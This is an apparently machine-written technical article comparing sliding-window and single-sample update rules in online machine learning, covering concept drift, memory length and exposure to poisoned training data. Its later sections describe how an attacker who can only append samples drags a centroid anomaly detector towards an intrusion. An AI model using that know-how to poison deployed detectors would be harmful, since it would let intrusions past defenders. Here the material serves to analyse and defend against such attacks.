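# Sliding-window and most-recent-sample updating in online machine learning: adaptation to drift and exposure to poisoned data

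## The two update policies and the terms needed to compare them

Online machine learning trains a model on samples that arrive one after another, updating it after every sample or every few samples. In batch learning, the whole training set is available before training starts. Engineers use online learning when there is too much data to store, or when what they want to predict keeps changing, as spam, card fraud, prices and network traffic do.

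An online learning system needs an update policy, a rule that sets which data are used to produce the next version of the model and how much weight they get. A sliding-window policy fits the model to the last n samples, dropping the oldest sample when a new one arrives. A most-recent-sample policy computes each update from the newest sample alone and then discards that sample, so older data influence the model only through its current parameters (the numbers that make up the model). The choice of policy governs how quickly the model adapts to real change, as well as how far and for how long an attacker can shift it by adding false samples to the training data.

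A detector that guards a web server has to deal with both drift and poisoned data. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyse a very simple design that has been widely used in security systems. Each piece of traffic is represented as a point x, a list of numbers. The detector keeps the mean c of its training points, called the centre, and raises an alarm for any point further than a fixed radius r from c. It does not need examples of attacks, so it can detect a new kind of attack if the traffic looks unusual enough.

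But normal traffic changes. Its profile depends heavily on the time of day, and the calls that programs make to the operating system, which are also commonly monitored, depend on which applications are running. A detector whose centre was fitted on Sunday night's traffic could raise alarms all through Monday morning, so it has to keep updating c, in the extreme case after every point.

The new points come from the server's traffic, and nobody verifies them before training, so anyone who can send a request to the server can add a point to its training data. *Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) describes the same vulnerability in biometric login systems. A legitimate user's gait changes over the years, so the system retrains on recent data, which it collects where intruders are also active.

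### Streams, drift and poisoning

A data stream consists of samples that arrive one after another from a source that may change. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) represents it as an infinite sequence of pairs (X₁, y₁), (X₂, y₂), …, where X is the input and y is its label. The traffic detector has no labels and uses only the inputs.

*Expected Similarity Estimation for Large-Scale Batch and Streaming Anomaly Detection* (Schneider, Ertel and Ramos, 2016) defines online learning as a setting in which the learner sees each sample once, in order, and can store only a small set of earlier samples. It must build each new predictor from the current predictor and the current sample. The paper also lists requirements from Domingos and Hulten (2001), including a small constant time per sample, a fixed amount of memory regardless of the stream's length,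 and a usable predictor at every moment. These requirements rule out keeping every sample and refitting on all of them.

Concept drift is a change over time in the distribution or relation that the model is meant to learn. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) defines drift as occurring when the distributions behind the samples at two time steps i and j differ. The change can be in the inputs, as when the server gets a new kind of visitor, which some authors call virtual drift. It can also be in the relation between input and label, as when a request that used to be harmless becomes a sign of attack, which they call real drift. Zaidi, Webb and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error*, see no need for the distinction in their experiments on forgetting. It is mostly unnecessary for comparing update policies too, because a window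 or a fixed rate of decay weights samples by their order of arrival, whichever part of the distribution has changed.

The timing of the change matters more. Drift is sudden when the new distribution replaces the old one at a single point in the stream. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives equipment failure and the COVID-19 pandemic's effect on consumers as examples. Drift is gradual when the two distributions coexist for a while and the new one supplies a growing share of the samples. Incremental drift is similar, but it passes through intermediate states and has no clear boundary between old and new. Drift is recurring when an earlier state returns, as weekday travel patterns do every Monday.

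Card fraud can show all of these kinds of drift. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives three examples: a change of policy brings on new tactics overnight, fraudsters adjust their methods over months, and a certain pattern returns every Black Friday. An update policy that suits the overnight change may do badly with the yearly pattern, because it has discarded the previous Black Friday's data by the time the pattern returns.

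A poisoned sample is one that an attacker has inserted or altered to change what the model learns. Kloft and Laskov give their attacker "append" permission but not "write" permission, which means that he can send new points but cannot edit or delete those already stored. This fits a server that stores its data securely but accepts new data from the public. Kloft and Laskov also assume, following an old principle of cryptography, that the attacker knows the algorithm. He also knows the current centre approximately, since anyone who can monitor the same traffic can compute almost the same mean.

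An integrity attack aims to get something harmful accepted. The attacker drags the centre towards his planned intrusion until the intrusion falls inside the radius. An availability attack aims to make the system useless, for instance by causing so many false alarms that the operator turns it off. Kloft and Laskov say that an integrity attack raises the rate of false negatives, while Laishram and Phoha say that it raises the rate of false positives. Both are describing an intruder who gets through, but a "positive" is an alarm in Kloft and Laskov's traffic detector and an accepted user in Laishram and Phoha's login system.

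Poisoning also differs from evasion, in which the attacker disguises a harmful request to resemble ordinary traffic and leaves the model unchanged. Unlike evasion, which works against a frozen model, poisoning requires a model that learns.

### The sliding window

Write the window's samples as x₁ to xₙ. For the traffic detector, fitting the model on the window just means taking the mean, c = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n. When a new sample x arrives and the oldest one, x_old, leaves, only two terms of the sum change, so the new centre is

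c' = c + (x − x_old)/n.

With a window of four readings, 10, 12, 11 and 15, the centre is 12. When a reading of 20 arrives and the 10 drops out, the formula gives 12 + (20 − 10)/4 = 14.5, the same as averaging 12, 11, 15 and 20 directly. The update takes the same few operations for any window size n.

The sliding window considered here removes the oldest sample. This is what people normally mean by the term, but other removal rules exist, and they matter a good deal to an attacker. The right window length depends on the speed of drift, and some systems adjust it as they run. In this comparison, the length n is fixed.

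The mean is an easy case because a sample's contribution can be removed from it completely. The same is true of any model built from counts. Zaidi and colleagues run Bayesian classifiers on a window using only a queue. They add one to the relevant counts when a sample enters the queue and subtract one when it leaves. The model is always identical to one fitted from scratch on the last n samples.

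Most models don't allow such subtraction. For them, "training on a window" can mean either refitting from scratch or starting from the old parameters and adjusting them to the window's current contents (a warm start). If fitting continues until it reaches a single best solution, the starting point makes no difference. If it stops after a few steps, as training of a neural network usually does, the new parameters lie somewhere between the old ones and the best fit to the window, so samples that left the store long ago still affect the model.

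The leak is easy to calculate for the mean. Suppose each update moves the centre only a tenth of the way from its old position to the mean of a 99-sample window. The data behind the centre then have an average age of 58 samples, compared with 49 under a full refit (own arithmetic), and a sample's influence never quite reaches zero, even after it leaves the window. Anyone who relies on the window to remove the influence of poisoned samples needs to know whether each update refits the model fully or moves it only part of the way.

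The update schedule can also vary. Laishram and Phoha consider a system that collects samples in a buffer and retrains when a set time has passed or when the classifier's performance falls below a threshold. The model does not change between retrainings, so samples that reflect real drift and poisoned samples both stay in the buffer without affecting it until the next one.

At the far extreme, the window never drops a sample. The centre is the mean of the whole stream, so after N samples each one has weight 1/N. Schneider and colleagues show that their detector, updated this way, matches the batch result exactly, which is ideal for a source that never changes. It is a poor choice for a drifting source because the millionth sample moves the centre only a millionth of the way towards that sample.

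### Updating on the newest sample

"Learning from the newest sample only" can refer to at least three procedures that behave quite differently, and arguments about the policy often go wrong because people mean different ones.

The crudest is strict replacement, in which the newest sample alone determines the model. For the traffic detector, this means c' = x. This is a sliding window of length 1. It follows any change at once but is hardly ever usable, because the centre shifts with the noise in each request and one false sample completely determines the model until the next sample replaces it.

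Far more common is a single gradient step. The system measures the model's error on the newest sample by a loss function, finds the direction in which the parameters would have to move to reduce that loss, and takes one step that way. For the traffic detector a natural loss is half the squared distance between x and c. A gradient step of size α then gives

c' = c + α(x − c) = (1 − α)c + αx.

The old centre keeps weight 1 − α and the newest sample gets α. This is a running average with exponential decay, which Schneider and colleagues call gradual forgetting and use as their alternative to a window. Setting α = 1 gives strict replacement. With any smaller α, older data still contribute to the average, although the system has stored none of them. Kloft and Laskov reach the same formula starting from a window. One of their removal rules, average-out, removes a copy of the centre instead of a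 real sample, so the window update becomes a running average with α = 1/n.

For models other than a mean, one gradient step reduces the influence of old data less evenly. A linear model, for example, predicts y as w·x, the sum of the inputs x times their coefficients w. If its loss is half the squared error, the step is w' = w + α(y − w·x)x. This step doesn't change the coefficient of an input that is zero in the newest sample. If an input is nonzero only in the daytime, its coefficient stays the same all night, however many samples arrive. So α measures the speed of forgetting exactly for a running mean but only loosely for most other models.

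The third procedure is passive-aggressive learning. *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms* (Crammer, Dekel and colleagues, 2006) introduced this family of methods for classification, regression and several related tasks. Each update solves a small constrained optimisation problem to find the smallest change to the model that makes it fit the newest sample properly.

A classifier with coefficients w assigns a sample x to class +1 or −1 by the sign of w·x. The method counts the sample as properly fitted when y(w·x), the score in the direction of the correct label y, is at least 1. The loss ℓ is the amount by which the score falls below 1, or zero if it does not. When ℓ is zero, the method leaves w unchanged, which is the passive part. When ℓ is positive, the smallest change to w that removes the loss is in the direction of yx. Adding τyx to w raises the score by τ‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the length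 of x, so the smallest sufficient correction has τ = ℓ/‖x‖². For a sample x = (3, 4) with label +1 and a current score of −1, the loss is 2 and τ is 2/25 = 0.08. The update adds (0.24, 0.32) to w and raises the score to 1.

This full correction is the aggressive part of the method, and its weakness is that it also applies to samples with wrong labels. The usual remedy is to cap the step, as the variant PA-I does by never letting τ exceed a constant C, the aggressiveness parameter. With C = 0.01, the sample above moves the score only from −1 to −0.75. The variant PA-II instead shrinks the step by adding 1/(2C) to the denominator of τ. The Python library scikit-learn offers both variants as options of one classifier, *sklearn.linear_model.PassiveAggressiveClassifier*. Its documentation also lists a warm-start option, which determines whether a new call to the fitting routine starts from the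 previous solution or erases it.

The cap comes at a price, and the known guarantees put a figure on it. The seminar slides of Behuet (2007), in *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms*, state the bound for PA-I. If no sample is longer than R, the number of mistakes is at most

max{R², 1/C} · (‖u‖² + 2C·L),

where u is any fixed classifier one cares to compare with and L is its total loss on the same stream. Below C = 1/R², a smaller C makes the bound worse through the term ‖u‖²/C, because timid steps take longer to learn anything. Above that value a larger C multiplies the comparison classifier's losses, which is where noisy and false labels enter. The bound compares the learner with a classifier that never changes. On a drifting stream every fixed classifier piles up losses sooner or later, so the guarantee gets weak just where an online learner is most needed.

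Passive-aggressive learning also has no fixed rate of forgetting. A sample that the model already fits does not change it, and a sample that caused a large correction keeps its influence until corrections from later samples undo it, however long that takes. Passive-aggressive learning belongs with the most-recent-sample updates because it computes each change from one sample, but the analysis by age that follows does not apply to it.

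### How much weight a sample of age t keeps

The clearest way to compare a window with a running average is by how much a sample contributes to the centre t steps after it arrives. The newest sample has age 0.

The window gives weight 1/n to every sample of age 0 to n − 1 and zero to every older sample. For the running average, repeatedly substituting the formula for c into itself shows that the newest sample has weight α, the one before it has weight α(1 − α), and in general a sample of age t has weight α(1 − α)^t. This weight falls by the same fraction with each step of age but never reaches zero.

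Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, work out the statistics of both sets of weights. Their purpose is to score a classifier on a stream, not to train one, but the arithmetic of a weighted average is the same. (Their α is the weight of the old value, so their 0.98 is a step size of 0.02 here.)

Comparing the two policies fairly requires an α that corresponds to a given n. Matching either of two natural quantities gives the same α.

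The first is the average age of the data behind the centre. In a full window the ages run from 0 to n − 1, so their average is (n − 1)/2. For the running average, the sum of t·α(1 − α)^t over all ages is (1 − α)/α. Setting the two equal gives 2(1 − α) = α(n − 1), and hence

α = 2/(n + 1).

If the true centre moves at a steady speed, each estimate lags behind it by that speed times the average age of its data, so a matched pair has the same lag.

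The other is noise. Suppose the samples are independent and each has variance σ² around a fixed centre. The mean of n samples then has variance σ²/n. The variance of any weighted average of independent samples is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. For the running average, that sum is α²/(1 − (1 − α)²), which simplifies to α/(2 − α). In Prati and de Faria's terms, the running average has an effective sample size of (2 − α)/α. Setting this equal to n gives α = 2/(n + 1) again.

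A window of 99 samples thus matches a step size of 0.02. In both cases the data have an average age of 49 and the estimate has a variance of σ²/99. The weights are distributed differently, however (own arithmetic). The newest sample has 2% of the weight in the running average and about 1% in the window. The running average gives more weight than the window to the 34 newest samples, which carry half of its total, and less to those of age 34 to 98. Samples of age 99 or more have no weight in the window but still have 13.5% of the total in the running average. In the running average, a sample of age 99 has about a quarter of the weight it would have had in the window one step earlier. The newest 228 samples are needed to account for more than 99% of the running average's weight.

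The matching rule needs care because the literature has more than one way of converting a step size into a memory length. *Distribution-Free One-Pass Learning* (Zhao and Zhou, 2017) defines a forgetting period of 1/α, the age at which a sample's weight has fallen to about 37% of the newest sample's, and treats it as a soft version of window size. For α = 0.02, the forgetting period is 50, roughly half the matched window size of 99 above. Both figures are correct, but they are not interchangeable, because the first describes how fast the weights fall and the second how much noise they average out.

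Average-out has the same problem. Because it sets α = 1/n, a running average labelled n = 99 is as noisy as a 197-sample window, and its data have an average age of 98 samples (own arithmetic). Part of any difference between average-out and an ordinary 99-sample window therefore comes from average-out's longer memory, and a larger α would remove that part.

The equality of noise also depends on the samples being independent, which they often aren't in real streams. Prati and de Faria measured the effect of correlation in the errors of a classifier that they had stopped updating, using a fading rate equivalent to α = 0.02. On Elec2, a stream of electricity-market records, neighbouring errors were so strongly correlated that the effective sample size shrank by a factor of 8.8, from 99 to about 11. On Airlines, a stream of flight records, the factor was only 1.04. Correlation also affects a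 window, though not by exactly the same factor, because the two policies weight pairs of samples differently. It doesn't affect the equality of average age, which depends only on the weights.

The two policies differ in how long their memory is and in how samples leave it. A suitable α can remove the difference in length, but in practice people often choose a large step for quick reaction and so get a memory much shorter than any window they would have accepted. The other difference remains at any setting. The window drops a sample all at once, and Schneider and colleagues warn that this can make predictions change abruptly even when nothing new has happened. Prati and de Faria report the same abrupt changes in their measurements when an old burst leaves the window. A running average has no such jumps, but there is also no date after which a given sample is certain to be gone.

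### Storage and computing cost

For simple models, the two policies take about the same time per update. By Prati and de Faria's count, the number of operations for each does not grow with the length of the stream or the window. The window needs more memory, however, because it has to keep its n raw samples so that each can be subtracted when it leaves, whereas the running average stores only the average. If the traffic detector describes each request by 1,000 numbers of 8 bytes each, a 99-sample window takes up about 800 kilobytes and a running average takes up 8 kilobytes (own arithmetic).

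The difference in computation between the two policies depends on the model. If a model cannot efficiently remove a sample, a sliding window requires a refit at every step. For the one-class support vector machine, a popular anomaly detector, Schneider and colleagues report that training computation grows with the square of the number of samples, so doubling the window length quadruples the computation for each refit.

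Learning from single samples can still take a lot of memory. Zhao and Zhou's method processes one sample at a time and reproduces the exact least-squares fit to all past data, with exponentially decaying weights. This requires storing a d × d matrix, where d is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the matrix takes 8 megabytes, ten times the size of the 99-sample window (own arithmetic).

The window's extra storage lets an operator remove a sample later found to be poisoned and refit the model, as long as the sample is still in the window. A most-recent-sample update discards each sample after using it, so unless the operator has kept a separate log or an earlier copy of the model, they can only wait for the poisoned sample's effect to fade.

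## Adapting to drift and forgetting what was learned

Matching a step size to a window length doesn't determine how long the memory should be. A model follows the noise in the last few samples if its memory is too short, and describes a source that has since changed if its memory is too long. For the traffic detector's centre, both errors have simple formulas, which together give the best memory length.

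### The best memory length under steady drift

Suppose the true centre is a single number that moves by δ with every sample, always in the same direction. Each sample equals the true centre plus independent noise of variance σ². The mean of the last n samples then has variance σ²/n. It also lags: its samples have an average age of (n − 1)/2, so it trails the current centre by δ(n − 1)/2, or roughly δn/2. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the lag:

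error ≈ σ²/n + δ²n²/4.

The noise term falls as n grows and the lag term rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives −σ²/n² + δ²n/2 = 0, and hence

n = (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3).

Let σ = 1 and δ = 0.01, so that the centre takes 100 samples to move by one standard deviation of the noise. The best window is then about 27 samples long and has an error of about 0.055, two thirds of it from noise and one third from lag (own arithmetic). A window of length 1, which is strict replacement, has an error of about 1, all of it from noise. A window of 200 also has an error of about 1, almost all of it from lag. The size of the error alone therefore does not show whether a window is too short or too long.

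Because of the cube root, the best window length changes slowly. If the drift becomes eight times as fast, the best window is still a quarter as long as before. A window half the best length raises the error by 42%, and one twice the best length raises it by 67% (own arithmetic). An engineer who is unsure how fast the source drifts therefore loses less by choosing a window that is somewhat too short than one that is too long.

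The matched running average has the same variance and lag, and therefore the same error. Under steady drift, the error depends on the length of the memory and not on which of the two policies is used. A most-recent-sample update can be as out of date as a long window. With α = 0.01, it matches a window of 199 samples, and its error in the example above is about 1.

The calculation assumes that samples arrive without delay, but labels often arrive late. Woźniak, Zyblewski and Ksieniewicz (2021), in *Active Weighted Aging Ensemble for Drifted Data Stream Classification*, give the example of credit approval, where the lender may wait two years to learn the correct label. The newest labelled sample is then two years old, and the delay adds to the lag under either policy. If every sample in the calculation arrived 100 samples late, the best window would shrink to about 10, but its error would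 still be about 1.2 (own arithmetic).

### Drift without a direction, and a bound for it

Steady drift is hard for any average to track because the lag builds up in one direction. If the centre instead takes independent random steps with mean zero and standard deviation δ, the steps partly cancel, and the squared lag of a window is about δ²n/3 instead of δ²n²/4. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.01 as before, the best window is 173 samples long and has an error of about 0.012 (own arithmetic). The best window is 27 samples if steps of the same size all point one way, so choosing a window requires knowing whether the steps share a direction as well as how large they are.

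The running average does slightly better than the window on this kind of drift. With matched memories, its squared lag is about δ²n/4, and its lowest error is 0.010, at an α of about 0.01 (own arithmetic). The window gives its oldest samples as much weight as its newest, although the oldest are the least informative about the current centre.

Zhao and Zhou prove a bound for directionless drift that covers more than a mean. In their model the output is y = w·x plus noise, and the true coefficients w change by a random step at every sample. The learner is their exponentially weighted least-squares method with step size α. They assume that the steps have mean zero whatever happened before, and that both steps and noise are sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution or rarer. Then, with probability at least 1 − p, the distance between the true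 and the estimated coefficients after t samples is at most

K · {A(1 − α)^t + B · [2σ\*√α + γ\*(r + x\*²)/√α]}, with B = √2 · (1 + √(3 ln(2t/p))).

Here σ\* grows with the noise, and γ\* grows with the drift steps. x\* is the length of the longest input, and A and r depend on the starting values. K is the largest norm reached by the matrix the method stores.

The term with A comes from a poor starting guess and fades exponentially, while the noise and drift terms remain. A larger α raises the noise term and lowers the drift term. Their squares are proportional to α and 1/α respectively, the same pattern as for the randomly moving centre, where the parts were proportional to 1/n and n.

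Zhao and Zhou give a short form of the bound, √α + 1/√α, which drops the constants. This form is unsuitable for choosing α because minimizing it always gives α = 1, which is strict replacement. The trade-off depends on the ratio of γ\* to σ\*. The bound does not cover steady drift, for which the lag grows as 1/α instead of 1/√α. K can become very large when recent inputs hardly vary in some direction, because those inputs then provide little information about some of the coefficients.

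### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Suppose the centre jumps once, by a distance Δ, and stays there. After t new samples, the window is still Δ(1 − t/n) from the new centre, and the running average is Δ(1 − α)^t from it. With the matched pair n = 99 and α = 0.02, the running average recovers faster at first. After 50 samples it has 36% of the jump left, while the window has 49%. The window catches up after about 80 samples and reaches the new centre after 99, when the running average still has 13.5% of the jump left (own arithmetic).

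Whether the running average or the window recovers first depends on the size of the jump. Suppose a software update moves normal traffic by three times the detector's radius, and the detector keeps training on the requests it flags. Ignoring noise, false alarms stop once the centre is within one radius of the new traffic. This takes 55 samples with the running average and 66 with the window. If the update moves the traffic by ten radii, the running average needs 114 samples and the window needs 90 (own arithmetic).

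A window that straddles a jump contains samples from two different sources. The traffic detector's centre then falls between the old traffic and the new, where there may be no real requests. Kozal, Guzy and Woźniak (2021), in *Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift*, measured how ensembles, which are groups of classifiers that vote, recover from a jump. Each member learns from one block of consecutive samples, and new members replace old ones. On a synthetic stream with one sudden change, ensembles that used larger blocks were more accurate before the change and fluctuated less. After the change, all the ensembles needed roughly the same number of blocks to recover, so those with larger blocks needed more samples.

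The obvious remedy is to use short blocks just after a change and long ones the rest of the time. Kozal and colleagues cut the block to 30 samples whenever a drift detector signalled a change, then let it grow by 10% at a time. This could shorten recovery by around half on streams with sudden changes. They saw no clear gain for gradual and incremental drift, partly because their method kept returning to full-sized blocks too early.

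In gradual drift, samples from the old and new sources arrive mixed together, which increases their variance. Suppose the share of the new source rises evenly from zero to one over 300 samples, and the two centres are 3σ apart. The overall mean then moves by 0.01σ per sample, as in the steady example. But halfway through, mixing has raised the variance of each sample from σ² to 3.25σ², so the best window is about 40 samples instead of 27 (own arithmetic). Gradual drift therefore needs a longer window than incremental drift at the same speed.

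Forgetting does the most direct harm when drift recurs. A server might receive 1,000 requests every day and 1,000 every night, with a different centre for each. A 99-sample window spends the first 99 requests of each shift readjusting, about a tenth of the time. It does no better on the hundredth night than on the second, because by evening it has dropped every earlier night. The running average hardly does better, since after 1,000 daytime requests at α = 0.02, all the previous nights together have a weight of about two billionths (own arithmetic). A longer window doesn't solve the problem for a simple mean either. A window of 2,000 samples always covers a full day and night, so its centre stays halfway between the two and is always wrong.

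A richer model can keep both patterns, and with such a model the most-recent-sample update may forget less than the window. In a linear model, a gradient step on a night-time sample doesn't change the coefficients of inputs that are nonzero only in the daytime. A window of 99 night-time samples has no information about those coefficients, so a refit from scratch loses what the model learned during the day. *Instance exploitation for learning temporary concepts from sparsely labeled drifting data streams* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) mentions another option, which is to store a separate model for each state and reuse it when that state returns. This takes extra memory, and the system has to recognise the state.

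### What experiments found about memory length

In 2018, Zaidi and colleagues tested the link between drift and memory on streams whose drift they controlled. Each stream had 5,000 samples with 200 binary inputs, half of them noise. Every ten samples, they took a random half of the inputs that were allowed to drift and changed their probabilities by a fixed amount, which was 0.05 for fast drift, 0.01 for medium and 0.0005 for slow. They used three Bayesian classifiers. Naive Bayes treats the inputs as independent once the class is known, A1DE allows each input to depend on one other, and A2DE allows two. They ran each classifier with windows of 20, 50 and 500 samples, and with exponential decay at rates of 0.15, 0.05 and 0.005.

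For naive Bayes under fast drift, the shortest window and the fastest decay gave the lowest error, consistent with the formula. Under medium drift, the middle settings did best. But under fast drift the two more complex classifiers did best with slower forgetting. Zaidi and colleagues traced this to three variables that never drifted, the class and two inputs. A long memory gave good estimates for those three, but no memory length worked for the rest, because a short window held too little data and a long one held outdated data.

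The same experiments compare a window against exponential decay, each at the best of its three settings. The table gives the average share of samples that each classifier misclassified.

| Drift | Naive Bayes, window / decay | A1DE, window / decay | A2DE, window / decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 25.3% / 18.6% | 33.7% / 28.3% | 36.1% / 40.8% |
| Medium | 5.3% / 6.0% | 4.7% / 5.0% | 8.3% / 6.3% |
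| Slow | 2.9% / 2.9% | 1.6% / 1.5% | 1.5% / 1.5% |

Neither a sliding window nor decay is better in every case, and under slow drift they perform almost equally. Under fast drift, naive Bayes did much better with decay, but some of the gap may come from decay's shorter memory. By the matching rule, a decay rate of 0.15 corresponds to a window of about 13 samples (own arithmetic), while the shortest window had 20. On three real streams (flights, electricity and sensor readings), the best window and the best decay rate differed by less than one percentage point in error.

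In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) trained classifiers to assign news headlines to 41 categories. They used 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published over the 71 months from February 2012 to December 2017. They assembled this benchmark to test a defence in which models of different ages vote, but they also measured how window length affects accuracy when there is no attack.

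An existing language model, RoBERTa, turned each headline into 768 numbers, and a linear classifier learned from those. For each of the last 35 months, Wang and Feizi trained the classifier on the n months before it and tested it on that month's headlines, 91,329 in all. Their results for all headlines and for four categories were:

| Window | All | World News | Politics | Travel | College |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
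| 1 month | 54.09% | 59.00% | 62.13% | 52.30% | 42.30% |
| 3 months | 53.77% | 46.59% | 57.52% | 56.65% | 49.30% |
| 6 months | 53.47% | 36.79% | 55.36% | 59.46% | 51.68% |
| 9 months | 53.43% | 31.39% | 54.31% | 61.63% | 54.20% |
| 12 months | 53.15% | 25.56% | 53.96% | 62.26% | 57.28% |

Eleven extra months of data lowered overall performance by less than one percentage point, but performance fell 33 points for World News and rose 15 for College. Wang and Feizi attribute the losses to drift and the gains to the larger amount of training data. Some of the drift may be editorial, since the site used most categories in only some of the months. If it had previously filed foreign news under a different heading, the classifier would learn the wrong label from older headlines.

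So a single stream can need a short history for some inputs and a longer one for others. Zaidi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the exception they found under fast drift, and suggested developing learners that forget at different rates for different inputs. With the headlines, an engineer can't simply use the one-month model for World News and the twelve-month model for College, because the category is what the classifier has to predict.

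The classifier trained on the shortest window, one month, performed best overall. An average month had 2,703 headlines, so this result is not evidence for updating on the newest sample alone.

Scarce labels also change the best window length. Korycki and Krawczyk ran classifiers on 14 synthetic streams of 500,000 to 1.2 million samples and let the system request labels for only a fixed share of them. After each new label, the classifier also trained on 100 samples drawn from a window of recent labelled ones. They measured performance with kappa, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. When half of the stream had labels, a decision-tree learner did best with a window of 10,000 labelled samples, reaching a kappa of 0.83. When only 1% had labels, it did best with a window of 100, reaching 0.71, compared with 0.53 for a window of 10,000. The tree also kept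 what it had learned from older samples, so these windows controlled only part of its memory.

As labels became scarcer, the best window shrank a hundredfold in labelled samples but much less in the length of stream it covered. With 50% of the labels, it held 10,000 labelled samples and spanned 20,000 samples of the stream. With 1%, it held 100 labelled samples and spanned 10,000. At the labelling rates in between, it held 1,000 labelled samples and spanned between 5,000 and 20,000 samples of the stream (own arithmetic).

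The formula for steady drift also gives a window of fewer labelled samples when labels are rare, because the centre moves further between labels. In the example with σ = 1 and δ = 0.01, labelling one sample in 100 makes the drift between labels as large as the noise, and the best window is two labelled samples (own arithmetic).

### Whether updating on the newest sample adapts fastest

Kozal and colleagues call fast adaptation the advantage of learners that update on every sample. The claim is fair when the alternative is a learner that updates only after each block of 1,000 samples. But a sliding window can also update on every sample, and a most-recent-sample update reacts faster than such a window only if its step size gives it a shorter memory.

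Strict replacement reacts faster than anything else, but its accuracy afterwards is poor. Suppose the centre jumps by 3σ and then stays put. Strict replacement follows at once and has an expected squared error of σ² at every later sample, or 100σ² in total over the first 100 samples. Over the same period, the total is about 80σ² for a 27-sample window, despite its large errors at first, and only about 42σ² for a 13-sample window (own arithmetic). Some averaging is therefore worth the delay even just after a large jump. Under steady drift, strict replacement beats a two-sample window only if the centre moves by more than 1.4σ from one sample to the next.

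Zhao and Zhou saw the same problem in their 2017 experiments. On four drifting streams, a step size of 0.5 gave much worse accuracy than no forgetting. By the matching rule, 0.5 corresponds to a window of three samples, which is too little data to fit even a simple linear model. Smaller nonzero step sizes all worked well, with little difference between them.

They also tried to predict a good step size α from the number of samples between changes, recommending the inverse of that number. On 12 synthetic streams, the values that worked well were 1 to 18 times the recommended ones. For a stream that changed every 10,000 samples, for example, α = 0.001 worked well, which corresponds to a window of 1,999 samples. Knowing how often the source changes gives a reasonable starting point for α, but the engineer still has to tune it.

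Their main comparison tested this method against other learners, including four that used windows, on 20 streams. Zhao and Zhou claim the best accuracy on 15 of them, but their results table supports 14, including one tie. On a stream of power-supply records, their method reached 80.5%, against 73.3% for the best window learner. On electricity prices, it reached 76.9%, against 85.3% for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new sample the label of the most similar sample in its window. These differences can't be attributed to the update policy alone, because the learners also used different kinds of model. A cleaner comparison is with the same linear fit without forgetting. On a synthetic stream with nine successive stages, forgetting raised accuracy from 69.7% to 90.1%. On the electricity stream, it added less than three percentage points, so the type of model probably explains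 much of the nearest-neighbour classifier's lead there.

Korycki and Krawczyk come closer to comparing the newest sample with a window within one learner. In one version of their method, the classifier trained again on only the newest labelled sample, and in another it drew the extra training samples from a window. The result depended heavily on the learner. With labels for half of each synthetic stream, the decision tree had a kappa of 0.86 without any repetition. One extra pass over the newest sample raised this to 0.87, but ten extra passes lowered it to 0.68 and a hundred to 0.41. With a hundred extra samples from the window, kappa stayed at 0.86.

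A linear classifier trained by gradient steps behaved differently. A hundred repetitions raised its kappa from 0.41 to about 0.68, whether they used the newest sample or the window. On 14 real streams with all labels available, repeating the newest sample worked better for this classifier. It reached 0.47 at the more aggressive default setting, while drawing from a window with a preference for recent samples gave 0.41. The tree did better with the window (0.64) than with the newest sample (0.57).

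Korycki and Krawczyk attribute the tree's losses to overfitting. Such a tree chooses its splits from accumulated statistics, so it counts a hundred copies of one sample as a hundred separate observations. For the gradient learner, repetition mostly acts as a larger step. For a running mean, a hundred steps of size 0.01 towards the same sample have the same effect as one step of size 0.63, which cuts the matching window from 199 samples to about two (own arithmetic). The linear classifier had been adapting too slowly at its original step size, even though every update used the newest sample.

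## How far one poisoned sample moves the model and how long it stays

A poisoned sample can move the model far, or it can leave a small error that lasts a long time. Exposure includes both effects, but a shorter memory increases the first and reduces the second. For the traffic detector's centre, the weights given to samples by age determine exactly how far one sample moves it and how long the effect lasts.

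### The size and duration of the shift

Suppose one poisoned sample lies at a distance M from the clean centre and all other samples are clean. In a window of n samples, it has weight 1/n, so it shifts the centre by M/n. The shift stays the same for n updates and then vanishes. In a running average that gives each new sample weight α, the shift is αM at first and αM(1 − α)^t after t more samples.

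Summed over every version of the model that the sample affects, the total shift is M for both methods. With the window, the sample shifts n versions by M/n each. With the running average, the shifts add up to αM · (1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + …) = αM · (1/α) = M. The total doesn't depend on n or α because a sample's weights over its lifetime always add up to 1.

The sum of the squared shifts does depend on the memory. For the window it is n · (M/n)² = M²/n. For the running average it is M²α/(2 − α), which also equals M²/n at the matched step size α = 2/(n + 1). The table gives this sum for M = 10, with distances in standard deviations of the noise (own arithmetic).

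| Memory | Window: shift | Window: updates it lasts | Running average: first shift | Running average: shift n samples later | Summed squared shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1, α = 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| n = 27, α = 0.071 | 0.37 | 27 | 0.71 | 0.097 | 3.7 |
| n = 200, α = 0.010 | 0.05 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.5 |

These results assume that the model is linear in its samples, so one sample's effect adds to the rest, and that the detector trains on the sample however far away it lies. They also assume that the attacker chooses the sample without looking at the model's current state. An attacker who adapts each sample to the current centre can have a larger effect. Finally, the memory has to stay fixed. If the centre is the mean of the whole stream, the summed shift has no limit. For example, a poisoned sample with M = 10 that arrives as the thousandth shifts the centre by 0.01,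 but by the millionth sample the summed shift has reached 69 and is still growing (own arithmetic).

If the harm from a poisoned sample is proportional to how far it shifts the model, memory length makes no difference, but if the harm grows with the square of the shift, a longer memory is safer. An intrusion detector fits neither case, because it either accepts a request or raises an alarm.

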